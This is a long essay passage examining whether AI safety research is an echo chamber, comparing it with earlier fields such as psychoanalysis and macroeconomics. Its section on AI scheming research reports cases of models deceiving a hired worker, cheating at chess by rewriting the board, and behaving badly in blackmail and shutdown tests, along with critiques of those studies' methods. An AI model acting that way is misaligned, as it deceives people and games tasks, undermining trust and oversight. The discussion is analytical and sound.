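The field's publishing habits are another sign of omission. Celia Ford described them in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024, so Ford was criticising a field that her publication's funder supports. That counts in favour of her article's independence, though an outlet in this position may have reasons to soften its criticism.

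Many safety researchers skip the usual journals and conferences and post their work on the preprint server arXiv or on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. One good reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Someone who expects AGI within two years may think there is no time to write papers. Another good reason is that peer review in computer science is poor, partly because overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now rely on preprints for similar reasons, so avoiding journals doesn't by itself set the safety field apart.

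In 2023, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, collected less flattering reasons. Safety researchers outside universities told him they didn't write machine learning papers because they didn't know how, or because everyone was too busy and nobody wanted to. Another reason was that "all the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Someone in an epistemic bubble might say that, because people can't want to talk to researchers whose work they have never come across.

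The consequences are visible in research on how neural networks work internally, where language processing researchers complained that newcomers trained in the safety field "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. This problem comes from omission and has nothing to do with catastrophe.

People outside the field cause some of the omission. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, legal and communications staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Another former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Nguyen's account covers such filters, since other people can restrict the information that reaches someone. But this filter removes evidence for the field's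 worries, so it can't explain why the field is worried.

### Explaining dissent away

None of these data measure what safety researchers think of the people they leave out. The clearest written example of distrust is in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of objections to the field's concerns. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, reserves the word "deniers" mainly for an extreme faction that rejects any concern about AI, even about existing systems. He accepts "skepticism" as a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, for which the evidence is weaker. But he doesn't always keep the two apart. He writes that many deniers call themselves skeptics, and he compares "AI risk denialism" to climate change denial.

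Yampolskiy offers six explanations of why people are skeptical:

- They have no training in the subject.
- They are experts in something else, such as computer vision.
- They belong to skeptics' organisations and question everything.
- They haven't read the literature.
- They have met only weak versions of the arguments.
- Their income or reputation depends on AI, or they are biased.

None of the six describes someone who has read the best arguments and found them weak. Yampolskiy, whose main remedy is education, thinks such people must be rare because it would be difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the literature and remain unconvinced.

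He also treats agreement differently depending on who agrees. He cites a broad consensus among AI safety researchers as a reason to take the danger seriously. When skeptics reply that most AI researchers aren't worried, he says that this misrepresents researchers' views and that facts aren't decided by vote anyway. Either principle would be defensible alone, but together they mean that only safety researchers' opinions count, and most people become safety researchers because they already think the danger is real. Nguyen describes a man who trusts certain people because they share his belief in the Paleo diet, then takes their agreement as further support for it.

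Yampolskiy passes on a recommendation from the risk researcher Seth Baum to "inoculate with advance warnings" against misinformation about superintelligence. Nguyen uses the same metaphor for a cult leader who predicts what outsiders will say. Warning people in advance is a standard way to protect them from false claims, and it is harmless if the claims really are false, but it would work just as well against a sound objection.

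Other parts of the paper would be out of place in an echo chamber. Yampolskiy calls skeptics smart and ethical people, answers several dozen of their objections, and credits earlier skeptics with correcting the exaggerated hopes of the first AI researchers. He admits that he would benefit if his field flourished. He also suggests that impartial juries of scientists from outside the field should evaluate the evidence, and someone who distrusted all outsiders would not propose this.

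Some of his explanations are also partly true. Most respondents in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, and AI companies do have a financial interest in denying danger. Explanations of why critics go wrong do harm when people offer them instead of answering the criticism, or apply them to a critic who has plainly done the reading.

It is hard to know how common the habit is. Yampolskiy is one of the field's most pessimistic members, and his paper is five years old. The October 2025 critic of the AGI-centred worldview described a similar habit among effective altruists, but relied on personal impressions. The habit seems rare in formal papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only about six safety papers in which the authors rejected the ethics field's framing outright, though people are more polite in papers than on forums.

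### The same habit among skeptics

Skeptics explain away their opponents in much the same way. Yampolskiy collected their insults, which include "crypto-religious", "luddite", "paranoid" and "megalomaniacal". In one critique he quotes, the writers say that only someone "unable to understand the nature of human intelligence" could conceive of a machine that surpasses human imagination or wisdom, then add that they mean no insult. Yampolskiy opposes the skeptics and quotes many of these remarks without context, so his collection shows that skeptics do this but not how often.

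In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society of AI researchers, considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. It was skeptical overall, and recommended outreach to tell people how unlikely radical outcomes were and how comfortable scientists felt. Yampolskiy recommends education for the opposite purpose. Each side assumed that the other lacked information, and neither suggested that it might have something to learn. The panel's description of scientists as comfortable no longer fits the profession well, since the median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 surveys gave extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at least a 5% chance.

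Academic distrust of the field is also partly distrust of its members. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Ford that academics had been suspicious, as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". According to Krueger, some established researchers read weakly supported claims on LessWrong and concluded that its members were ignorant and overconfident. If those researchers then stopped reading, they would have missed any better arguments there. Ethics researchers also question the field's motives, suspecting that talk of extinction helps AI companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 26 ethics papers whose authors rejected the safety field's framing, over four times the number of safety papers whose authors rejected the ethics field's framing.

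### Where the labels fit

"Bubble" fairly describes the part of the safety field that trains its newcomers, raises its money and publishes its results within its own institutions. It fits the ethics conferences at least as well. It also fits the many machine learning researchers who have never encountered the safety field's basic arguments. Because there are so many of them, what they have missed may matter more than what the other groups have missed.

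To expose safety and ethics researchers to each other's views, Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields. Exposure alone may not be enough, since safety researchers already mention ethics in about 40% of their papers but seldom discuss its positions.

The term "echo chamber" describes how some people argue about AI safety better than it describes any organisation. In Nguyen's account, echo chambers teach their members to treat disagreement itself as proof of incompetence or bad faith, and people on both sides of the debate have argued this way in print. But an echo chamber also requires members to agree on core beliefs in order to belong. The Alignment Forum comes closest to having such a rule, because newcomers must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. In principle, good work earns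 that trust whatever the newcomer's opinions, and the field's forums have carried essays by Katja Grace, Quintin Pope and other critics. A subtler sign of an echo chamber would be safety researchers judging a writer less competent for being an outsider. A survey could test for this by showing them the same argument under the names of an insider and an outsider, but nobody appears to have run one.

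Neither label fits the people who argue with skeptics directly. The two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration did not converge, even though the typical skeptic put in eighty hours. But participants could summarise one another's arguments well, and the worried group's estimates fell slightly, whereas members of an echo chamber would have dismissed the arguments or grown more certain. The *AI 2027* team also met Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly and wrote an essay with them. These people have heard the objections and think the objectors are worth talking to. If they still share premises that most outsiders reject, the reason is neither ignorance of other views nor distrust of those who hold them.

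## Selection or groupthink as the source of shared premises

People in the safety field who have heard the skeptics out may still share premises because they accepted those premises before they joined. This would be a selection effect, a pattern in a group's beliefs that comes from who joins and who leaves, not from members changing their minds. The usual rival explanation is groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in the 1970s for what happens when members of a close group want to agree so much that they fail to weigh alternatives. In that case people would arrive with mixed views and adopt the premises later, because they would lose friends, jobs or standing if they doubted them openly.

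### How a field can agree without pressure

Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, and 1,000 of them believe that transformative AI is coming soon and could be catastrophic. If 5% of the believers join the safety field and 0.1% of the other 9,000 do, the field gets 50 believers and 9 others. About 85% of its members then hold the premise, compared with 10% of all researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind.

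The odds that a member holds the premise equal the odds in the whole population multiplied by how many times likelier believers are to join than doubters. Here the population's odds are 1 to 9 and believers are 50 times as likely to join, so the odds among members are 50 to 9, and about 85% of them hold the premise. Departures can push this share higher. If four of the nine doubters leave because they think the work is misconceived, and five of the 50 believers leave for ordinary reasons, 45 of the remaining 50 members hold the premise, or 90%.

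Groupthink alone would have to be strong to produce the same majority. If belief did not affect who joined, about 6 of the 59 members would hold the premise on arrival, and 44 of the other 53 would have to adopt it afterwards.

People who change their minds after joining the field may have done so because the arguments are good. Any test therefore has to distinguish between selection, groupthink and good arguments.

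| | Selection | Social pressure | Good arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers' beliefs | Already like the members' | Like those of outsiders | Like those of outsiders |
| Change over the years | Little | Towards the majority, whatever it believes | Towards the better-supported view, even against the majority |
| Private beliefs | Match public ones | More doubtful than public ones | Match public ones |
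| Beliefs of people who leave for unrelated reasons | Stay the same | Drift back | Stay the same |

The explanations can all be partly true. A person already inclined to worry may join the field, hear a strong argument, and keep quiet about a remaining doubt. Members may also be unable to tell which of these happened to them, because a belief picked up from friends feels much like one reached by reasoning.

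### Theists among philosophers of religion

Researchers have studied the same puzzle most closely in the philosophy of religion. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 72.3% of the 47 specialists in that field were theists, compared with 11.6% of the rest (De Cruz 2018, *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*). When the organisers repeated the survey in 2020, 18.93% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism and 66.95% towards atheism (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Among specialists in philosophy of religion, 69.5% favoured theism (*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*).

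The 2009 figures imply that about a quarter of the theists had specialised in philosophy of religion, compared with 1.6% of everyone else. Theists were therefore about fifteen times as likely to be in the field. That is well short of the fifty in the example above, but enough to turn a small minority of philosophers into a large majority of the field. The survey can't show why, because it recorded what philosophers believed when they took it, not when they chose their subject.

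Helen De Cruz therefore asked philosophers of religion open questions about why they had entered the field and whether their religious beliefs had changed. She recruited them through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and analysed 139 sets of answers. Two graduate students sorted the answers into categories without knowing the respondents' age, gender or country.

| Change in religious belief | Share of respondents |
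| --- | --- |
| Little or none | 18.0% |
| Same beliefs, better grounded or more sophisticated | 16.5% |
| Less extreme or dogmatic | 15.8% |
| From religious belief to atheism or agnosticism | 12.2% |
| From atheism or agnosticism to religious belief | 9.4% |
| From one religious view to another | 3.6% |
| Other, often a complicated history | 23.7% |

Slightly more people had moved away from theism (17) than towards it (13), the opposite of what we would expect if pressure from a theist majority explained the field's beliefs. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics in the sample, 12 had once been believers, while only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics. Respondents' reasons for entering the field also fit selection. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience, and only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread their views.

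De Cruz explains the number of former believers by arguing that the field attracts people who care about religion, and that such people usually have a religious background. Lifelong atheists are, on her account, less likely to find the subject interesting. If she is right, selection shapes a field's dissenters as well as its majority. Something similar may be true of AI safety, since several of its long-standing critics, including the founders of Mechanize, worked for years in organisations close to the field.

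The study is far from conclusive. Many of those who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before they had specialised, so their change shows little about the field's influence. People misremember why they hold their beliefs, and De Cruz expects philosophers especially to understate influences that aren't arguments. The study also missed people who had left the field, including any atheists who found it unwelcoming and any theists who lost both faith and interest.

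In *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, Draper and Nichols make the opposite diagnosis, blaming cognitive bias and group influence for work in the field that they find too partisan, too polemical, too narrow and too often judged by religious standards. They think religion's emotional and social side makes both influences worse. Experiments that De Cruz cites support part of this, since theists rate arguments for God's existence more highly than atheists do, and atheists prefer arguments against it. But philosophers could have had that bias before entering the field, so the experiments are better evidence of prejudice than of pressure from colleagues.

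De Cruz thinks selection alone gives philosophers little reason to doubt their conclusions, unless their field attracts worse reasoners. She worries more about what she calls constraint, the way a shared background limits which options anyone considers. She compares it to a puzzle that appears to have three possible answers. Someone who weighs them fairly and chooses one, then learns that pages were torn out of the book and there were 30 answers, should become less confident despite having done nothing wrong. Most philosophers of religion, for example, choose between Christianity, a generic theism and scientific naturalism, and seldom examine Jain or Mormon ideas.

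This may be the most useful lesson for AI safety. Someone could carefully compare fast and slow takeoffs and still be overconfident if they had never seriously considered that AI might spread gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But unlike De Cruz's philosophers, people in AI safety have heard this alternative argued at length.

The outsiders in such comparisons are not neutral either. According to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, students who lean towards atheism are more likely to continue in philosophy because the subject has a reputation for hostility to religion. Some become professors and design courses that give the next students the same impression. The essay offers no data for this, but the mechanism is plausible and would also apply to machine learning, since people who think advanced AI would be a disaster have a reason not to spend their careers building it.

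The safety field's own recruitment, by contrast, barely changes opinion outside the field. In the example, 950 of the 9,941 researchers who don't join hold the premise, so their share falls only from 10% to 9.6%.

### When shared premises help

Scientists in healthy fields also share premises that outsiders may not hold. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn called most scientific work "normal science", in which researchers have stopped arguing about fundamentals and solve puzzles within a shared theory, or paradigm. He thought this made them better at finding the theory's flaws, because researchers committed to a theory measure things so precisely, and in such obscure areas, that they notice discrepancies nobody else would have looked for. If enough of these remain unexplained, the field enters a crisis and may replace the theory.

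Kuhn also wrote, in a later essay quoted by Le Poidevin (2021), that a scientist's move to a new theory is "often better described as conversion than as choice". If so, an argument that looks decisive to outsiders may do little to persuade insiders.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell a fruitful commitment from a stubborn one. In his account, members of a research programme agree not to give up a hard core of claims, and when predictions fail they adjust a protective belt of lesser assumptions instead. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Both adjustments protected Newton's law, but only the first predicted something new that turned out to be true. Lakatos called a programme progressive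 if its adjustments keep making successful new predictions, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

In Lakatos's terms, the claim that transformative AI could escape human control belongs to the hard core of AI safety, while the date, the speed of takeoff and the design of the first dangerous system belong to the protective belt. People in the field have revised all three. By Lakatos's standard the record is mixed. In a 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted much of the technology of the following years. But the field has replaced hand-designed agents with language models as the likely source of danger, and a critic could call that an adjustment that rescued the conclusion after its original support weakened. The change would count as progressive if the new version of the argument predicted behaviour in language models that people who reject the hard core did not expect.

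The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models to study how much agreement a group of scientists should want. Each simulated scientist chooses between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. They use whichever method they think is better, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone comes to favour the old method, they all stop testing the new one, so the group never finds out if it was wrong to reject it.

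A group that shares all its results can abandon the better of two methods after one unlucky batch of trials. If the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 51%, a hundred trials of the new method will show fewer than 50 successes about 38% of the time. Zollman found that groups that share everything settle quickly but are more often wrong, while groups with fewer connections take longer and are more often right, because some members keep testing the unpopular option. Stubborn members have the same effect. But if a group is both stubborn and poorly connected, disagreement lasts so long that the group fails to settle on the better method in a reasonable time. Diversity therefore helps when it lasts long enough for the evidence to come in and then ends. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later showed that having fewer connections helps mainly when the problem is hard, with little difference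 between the methods and little data.

On this model, a uniform group can make a larger one more diverse. Around 2008, most AI researchers had no interest in whether machines might improve themselves, but a small, self-selected group kept working on the question. Its members agreed with one another far more than with the rest of their profession, and this was useful to the profession as a whole. If the group had admitted people in proportion to general opinion, it would have spent most of its time debating whether the question was worth studying.

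### When they stop helping

The scientists in Zollman's models get results from every trial, so a bad idea eventually loses support. This condition may fail in AI safety. Parts of the field's case can be tested, such as forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do or claims about how they behave under test. But the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would take over can't be tested before the event. If members of the field share such a premise, no run of bad results will make them reconsider it, so criticism from people who don't share it matters more.

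In Zollman's model, scientists also never leave the field, whereas real scientists do and take their objections with them. Suppose 100 people study the case for a premise, 60 find it weak and move to other work without explaining why, and 40 stay. A newcomer who asks everyone in the field will hear that all 40 found the case convincing, but not that 60 others found it weak. This is the process Nuño Sempere suspected. It doesn't require anyone to behave badly, and those who stay may be entirely open to criticism, but they never hear the 60 objections.

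A field can reduce this loss by asking people why they are leaving and publishing the answers, or by paying some of them to write up their doubts. Open Philanthropy's essay contest, in which Quintin Pope won a prize, was a step in this direction, but someone who lost interest after reading two articles was unlikely to enter.

### What exists for AI safety

To tell selection from groupthink, someone would need to record newcomers' beliefs before their first course or job, ask the same people again every year or two, and follow those who leave. The survey of philosophers shows that this is feasible. Its organisers compared the answers the same people gave in 2009 and 2020, which let them distinguish philosophers changing their minds from younger philosophers replacing older ones. Most of the net shifts among these people were under two percentage points.

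The evidence on AI safety is less direct. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* breaks down AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers by experience. Those with five years or less in the field saw more risk from advanced AI than more experienced researchers did. Researchers who had thought more about human-level AI also saw more risk and were keener on safety research. As in Field's survey, familiarity and concern are linked, but it is unclear which came first. Both surveys cover AI researchers in general, so they don't show what happens to people after they join the safety field.

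The same analysis uses an early 2021 survey of people interested in AI safety. One of the survey's organisers estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining the dangers of advanced AI. People who arrive this way encounter the field's central argument before they meet its members, so pressure from colleagues is less likely to be the source of their first belief. It is unknown whether the videos persuaded them or attracted viewers who were already inclined to agree.

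There is some evidence that argument alone can change people's minds. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes a follow-up of AI researchers who had been interviewed about AI risk, in which 82 of the 86 contacted replied. Those who had heard of AI safety before the interview were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments. Those new to the subject may have been more likely to change their beliefs or do something different at work afterwards, though this pattern was uncertain. A single conversation puts much less pressure on people than a job or a circle of friends does, so any lasting change probably came from the interview's content or from politeness towards the interviewer.

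Better data may already exist. A commenter on the analysis of the 2021 and 2022 surveys, who was involved in Alignment Jams (short events where participants try out safety research), offered to share surveys of participants' attitudes before and after an event. The commenter also mentioned a survey of 70 people about which arguments had converted them. These surveys were available privately, in anonymised form. A before-and-after survey of one event would miss slow changes, but it would record what people believed when they arrived.

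The pressure explanation predicts hidden doubt. If many members praised a view they privately doubted, their colleagues would overestimate its support when asked to guess the results of a survey. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers were impressively accurate at predicting what their community thought of different research directions. They also didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment or covered the range of possible approaches well, which would be a surprising admission from a conformist group. However, these questions concern technical choices, on which people in the field disagree openly. Nobody's job is likely to depend on their opinion of a particular method, while an employee of a safety organisation who decided that the whole danger was remote might feel obliged to resign. Asking researchers to guess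 how many colleagues privately doubt that danger would be a stronger test for hidden doubt.

The available accounts of change over time also fit selection better than pressure to conform, though only loosely. When Ben Garfinkel recalled that the community had become less sure of a sudden catastrophe, the person who disputed his memory attributed most of the shift to new arrivals. *Big Picture AI Safety* covers only people who already took existential risk seriously, so most of the selection had happened before its interviews began.

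### How much a selected majority proves

If selection explains the field's shared premises, nobody needs to be ashamed of them, and members have no special reason to distrust their own reasoning. But their agreement is still weaker evidence for those premises than people sometimes assume. If only 500 of the 10,000 researchers in the example held the premise, the same rates of joining would give the field 25 believers and about 9.5 others. Support among researchers would have halved, but the share of the field's members who hold the premise would have fallen only from 85% to 72%.

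The field's size is more informative, because it falls from 59 people to about 35. But size is also a poor guide, since a rich donor could double it without anyone finding a new reason to worry about AI.

A skeptic who accepts this should apply it to both sides. Few philosophers would say that the specialists' 69.5% settles whether God exists, and the 66.95% of the wider profession on the other side doesn't settle it either, because many of them have never studied the arguments. Similarly, the lower estimates of risk among AI researchers in general come partly from people who have barely heard the arguments for concern.

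Changes of mind are better evidence than a head count, because they can't be explained by who chose to enter the field. Yoshua Bengio's move towards the worried side is stronger evidence than the agreement of a dozen people who joined the field because they were already worried. But people remember famous converts and forget obscure ones, and they are more likely to hear about those who joined their own side. De Cruz's approach of surveying a whole group and counting changes in both directions avoids some of this bias. A similar survey on AI would have to include people who studied the case for catastrophe and then went back to other work.

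## Earlier fields whose internal debates missed an outside criticism

The philosophy of religion shows how a field can come to share a premise, though nobody can check whether that premise is true. In some other fields, researchers argued for years before somebody checked a premise they shared.

### Psychoanalysis

In the early 1940s the British Psychoanalytical Society nearly split over theories of how small children's minds work. Melanie Klein held that babies have complex unconscious fantasies from their first months, and that an analyst can interpret a child's play much as Sigmund Freud interpreted adults' dreams. His daughter Anna Freud thought that such fantasies came later and that children needed a different kind of treatment. The two camps debated formally from 1942 to 1944, and the Society stayed together by giving each camp its own training course.

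Both camps relied mainly on what trained analysts concluded from their sessions, though Klein's side also cited some direct observation of infants. The dispute was not about whether patients recovered more often than they would have without an analyst. Hans Eysenck, a psychologist hostile to psychoanalysis, raised that question in 1952. Using reports on more than 7,000 patients, he calculated that 44% improved after psychoanalysis, 64% after other psychotherapy, and about 72% with only custodial care or treatment by a family doctor.

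These figures were weak evidence because nobody had assigned the patients at random, so the groups probably differed from the start, and because Eysenck counted people who broke off their analysis as failures. Leaving them out raises the 44% to about 66%. In 1971 Allen Bergin counted the psychoanalytic cases again under other defensible rules and got 83%. When Mary Smith and Gene Glass combined about 375 controlled studies in 1977, they found that the average person in psychotherapy had done better than 75% of untreated people. Eysenck was right that nobody had yet shown that therapy worked, but he was wrong to suggest that it did nothing.

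The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum attacked the theory itself in 1984. Freud had argued that an analysis cures a patient only if its interpretations match something real in that patient, so a cure confirms the interpretations. Grünbaum replied that this argument fails if patients also recover without analysis or with rival treatments, and that patients may produce the memories their analyst expects. His objection applied equally to Klein and Anna Freud. Psychoanalysis lost its hold on American psychiatry in these decades, though new drugs and cheaper therapies probably contributed more than either critic.

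### Macroeconomics before 2008

Macroeconomists of the 1980s and 1990s disagreed about why recessions happen. One school thought recessions were an economy's efficient response to changes in technology, while New Keynesians blamed prices and wages that adjust too slowly. By the 2000s many on both sides used the same kind of mathematical model, which included very little about banks and financial markets.

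During the financial crisis, in November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had seen it coming. A group of scholars convened by the British Academy replied in July 2009, blaming "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". Other economists then wrote to her that their answer left out the profession's preference for mathematical technique over the real world.

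The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) duties include warning governments about economic dangers, but its message from 2004 to 2007 was one of continued optimism, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). In Iceland, banks had grown from about 100% of national output in 2003 to almost 1,000%. A member of the IMF's board said the country was functioning like a hedge fund, but the 2007 staff report called Iceland's prospects "enviable".

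The IMF warned repeatedly that trade and borrowing imbalances between countries could make the dollar collapse, but it did not connect them to the danger building up inside banks. Its staff could argue about a serious risk while agreeing that sophisticated financial markets needed little regulation. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed this oversight on groupthink, deference to the governments of rich countries, and models that included only rudimentary finance. Several senior staff members said that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career".

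The IMF (2011) published its staff's reply, which called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". The staff pointed out that the great majority of financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also missed the crisis. The people who had seen it coming were largely macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, which weakens the case for bringing in outsiders. One of them, Raghuram Rajan, was the IMF's own chief economist when he warned in 2005 that new financial practices had made the world riskier. The profession had critics but did not act on their warnings, so counting dissenters would not have revealed the problem.

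### Genes for depression

Around 2000, researchers who studied the genetics of depression often chose a gene with a plausible role in mood and compared its variants in people with and without the illness. Their favourite was a gene that affects serotonin, the brain chemical that Prozac acts on. When studies gave conflicting results, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed in 2003 that a short version of the gene raises the risk of depression only in people who have been through stressful events. Others thought the gene mattered but researchers had been testing the wrong variant of it.

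A 2009 analysis, described in NEJM Clinician, pooled 14 studies of 14,250 people to test Caspi's finding and found no such effect. Neuroskeptic (2011), in *Revenge Of The Depression Gene*, recalled that such news had "rocked" psychiatric genetics. A larger pooled analysis in 2011, which covered more kinds of stress, did find the effect. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2014 review, counts almost 200 genes that researchers had tested, with little agreement among research groups.

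Most sides in the debate over how genes and stress combine to affect depression assumed that a single common gene variant could have an effect large enough to detect in a few hundred people. Geneticists who scanned the whole genome in very large samples doubted this. In one such scan, the variant most strongly linked to depression raised the odds by only about 4%. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would require about 34,100 people, while a typical study of how genes and stress combine had 345.

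In 2019 Border and colleagues published an analysis plan, then tested the 18 genes most studied for links to depression in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They also checked whether trauma or poverty changed the genes' effects. They found no clear evidence for any of the famous variants, and as a group the 18 genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes. They calculated that crude measurement of depression, which defenders had raised as a problem with large studies, was unlikely to explain the result. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* later cited their work as a reason for psychiatry to move away from this approach.

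Selective publication had kept the debate going. In a review of studies from 2000 to 2009, 96% of new findings were positive, but only 27% of attempts to replicate them were. A reader of the journals would have seen real disagreement about each gene but little sign that the whole approach was failing.

### Talking to apes

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Washoe. She learned 132 signs in a few years and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Other researchers taught a chimpanzee to use tokens and a gorilla to sign. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that the researchers never specified what would count as language and assumed they would know it when they saw it.

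Herbert Terrace of Columbia University hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild apes. He and his colleagues analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's multi-sign utterances and at first found patterns that looked like rules of grammar. Videotapes then showed that Nim's teachers had unknowingly prompted most of his signing. His longest utterance, of 16 signs, was a jumbled, repetitive demand for an orange. After Terrace published these findings in 1979, funders withdrew from the whole field.

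Terrace was an insider who had hoped to show that apes could make sentences. His criticism succeeded partly because he had the recordings and was willing to accept that he had been wrong. It may have had too much influence, because the collapse in funding discouraged research on whether apes could understand language as well as whether they could make sentences. A bonobo named Kanzi later responded correctly to most of several hundred unfamiliar spoken requests, though this is a much lesser ability than making sentences.

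### The comparison with AI scheming

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, is repeating some of these mistakes. They argue that researchers, many from one close community that expects AGI soon, have made strong claims based on anecdotes, studies without proper comparisons, vague theories and descriptions that make AI systems sound too human. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future.

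The best-known example Summerfield and colleagues discuss is a report that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and told the worker that it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for GPT-4. In another study, researchers told models to answer some questions wrongly, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues note that this might show only that models follow instructions. They also ask whether a model that wavers between finishing a task and obeying a shutdown order would waver just as much between two desserts if it had conflicting instructions about which to recommend. If it would, the behaviour seems alarming only because of the shutdown scenario.

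Some results hold up better under this scrutiny than others. In a study where models played chess against a powerful program, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as frequent cheating. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. The study also counted some unexpected moves as cheating, although the model might have played badly.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the criticism and agreed with much of it, including that controls are needed to estimate how often a model will misbehave. But he argued that controls matter less when the purpose is to find any failure. If a company claims that its model always follows certain rules, one violation disproves the claim. He also objected to the suggestion that his team had buried an admission that its blackmail scenario was contrived, saying the team had presented the work as a stress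 test throughout.

He rejected the complaint about human language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster does not reveal the actor's own desires. He replied that people mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant, so it makes sense to ask what that character wants. A commenter added that deception cannot be defined without beliefs, since a deceiver must try to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Summerfield and colleagues define deception in much the same way. The two sides disagree about whether the experiments have shown that a model privately holds the true belief, and further experiments could help settle this.

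They concede that their comparison fails in one respect, because apes were not becoming more capable every few months and AI models are. Their criticism therefore applies to the methods of studies published by mid-2025, not to what later systems can do. They also have ties to the safety field. They wrote from the UK's AI Security Institute and thank Geoffrey Irving, who once cited himself as evidence that the field was varied.

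### Critics who were wrong

In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the evidence for global warming, founded the Berkeley Earth project to check it. Skeptics said that growing cities had raised temperature readings, that many weather stations were badly sited, and that climate scientists had selected and adjusted their data to get the results they wanted. Muller's team collected records from about 39,000 stations and used its own statistical methods. The project's funders included a foundation associated with Charles Koch, an industrialist who had supported groups opposed to climate policy.

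In 2011 the team reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, close to what the established groups had found. Badly sited stations and urban heat made little difference to the trend. Muller changed his mind, and in 2012 wrote that people had caused almost all the warming. The blogger Anthony Watts, who had collected photographs of badly sited stations, had promised to accept whatever Muller found, but he rejected the result.

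A government that gives a mistaken outside critic power over policy can do far more damage than a journal that publishes him. Peter Duesberg, a distinguished molecular biologist, argued in respected journals from 1987 that HIV does not cause AIDS. AIDS researchers answered him, and from 1996 new combinations of HIV drugs cut deaths sharply. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, still put Duesberg on an advisory panel in 2000, and his government delayed providing the drugs. Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

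### Why famous cases mislead

The table sorts these criticisms by whether the field examined them seriously at the time and whether they were correct. Some placements are rough. For example, psychologists took Eysenck seriously long before most psychoanalysts did, and he was only partly right.

| | The critic was right | The critic was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The field examined the criticism | Terrace on apes | Muller on temperature records, Duesberg on HIV |
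| The field mostly passed over it | Rajan on finance, Eysenck on the lack of evidence for psychoanalysis | Inventors of perpetual motion machines |

The bottom right cell holds the most criticisms, but few of them are famous. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, which had wasted much of its time. Hardly anyone can name the inventors it turned away, because they were wrong and their ideas led nowhere.

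Suppose that outsiders make 1,000 criticisms of various fields and that 50 are right. If people remember 40 of the correct criticisms and 19 of the wrong ones, about two thirds of those they remember will be right. Someone who learns from these stories will conclude that an ignored critic usually has a point, although only one in 20 did. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but any tendency to remember correct criticisms better than wrong ones will make ignored critics seem right more often than they were.

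The IMF Independent Evaluation Office listed analysts who had warned of trouble by 2006, but it compiled the list after the financial crisis, so the list includes nobody who confidently predicted a different disaster. IMF staff pointed out that an institution that warns more often will also raise more false alarms, and that governments may then stop listening.

People also identify the shared premise in hindsight. Economists in 2006 shared thousands of beliefs, most of them harmless or true, and their neglect of finance stands out only because the financial system failed.

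### Who could run the test

Whether these disputes ended depended partly on how much a decisive test would have cost and who could run it.

| Dispute | Decisive test | Cost | Who could run it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ape sentences | Watch recordings of whole conversations | Long hours of work | Terrace, who owned the tapes |
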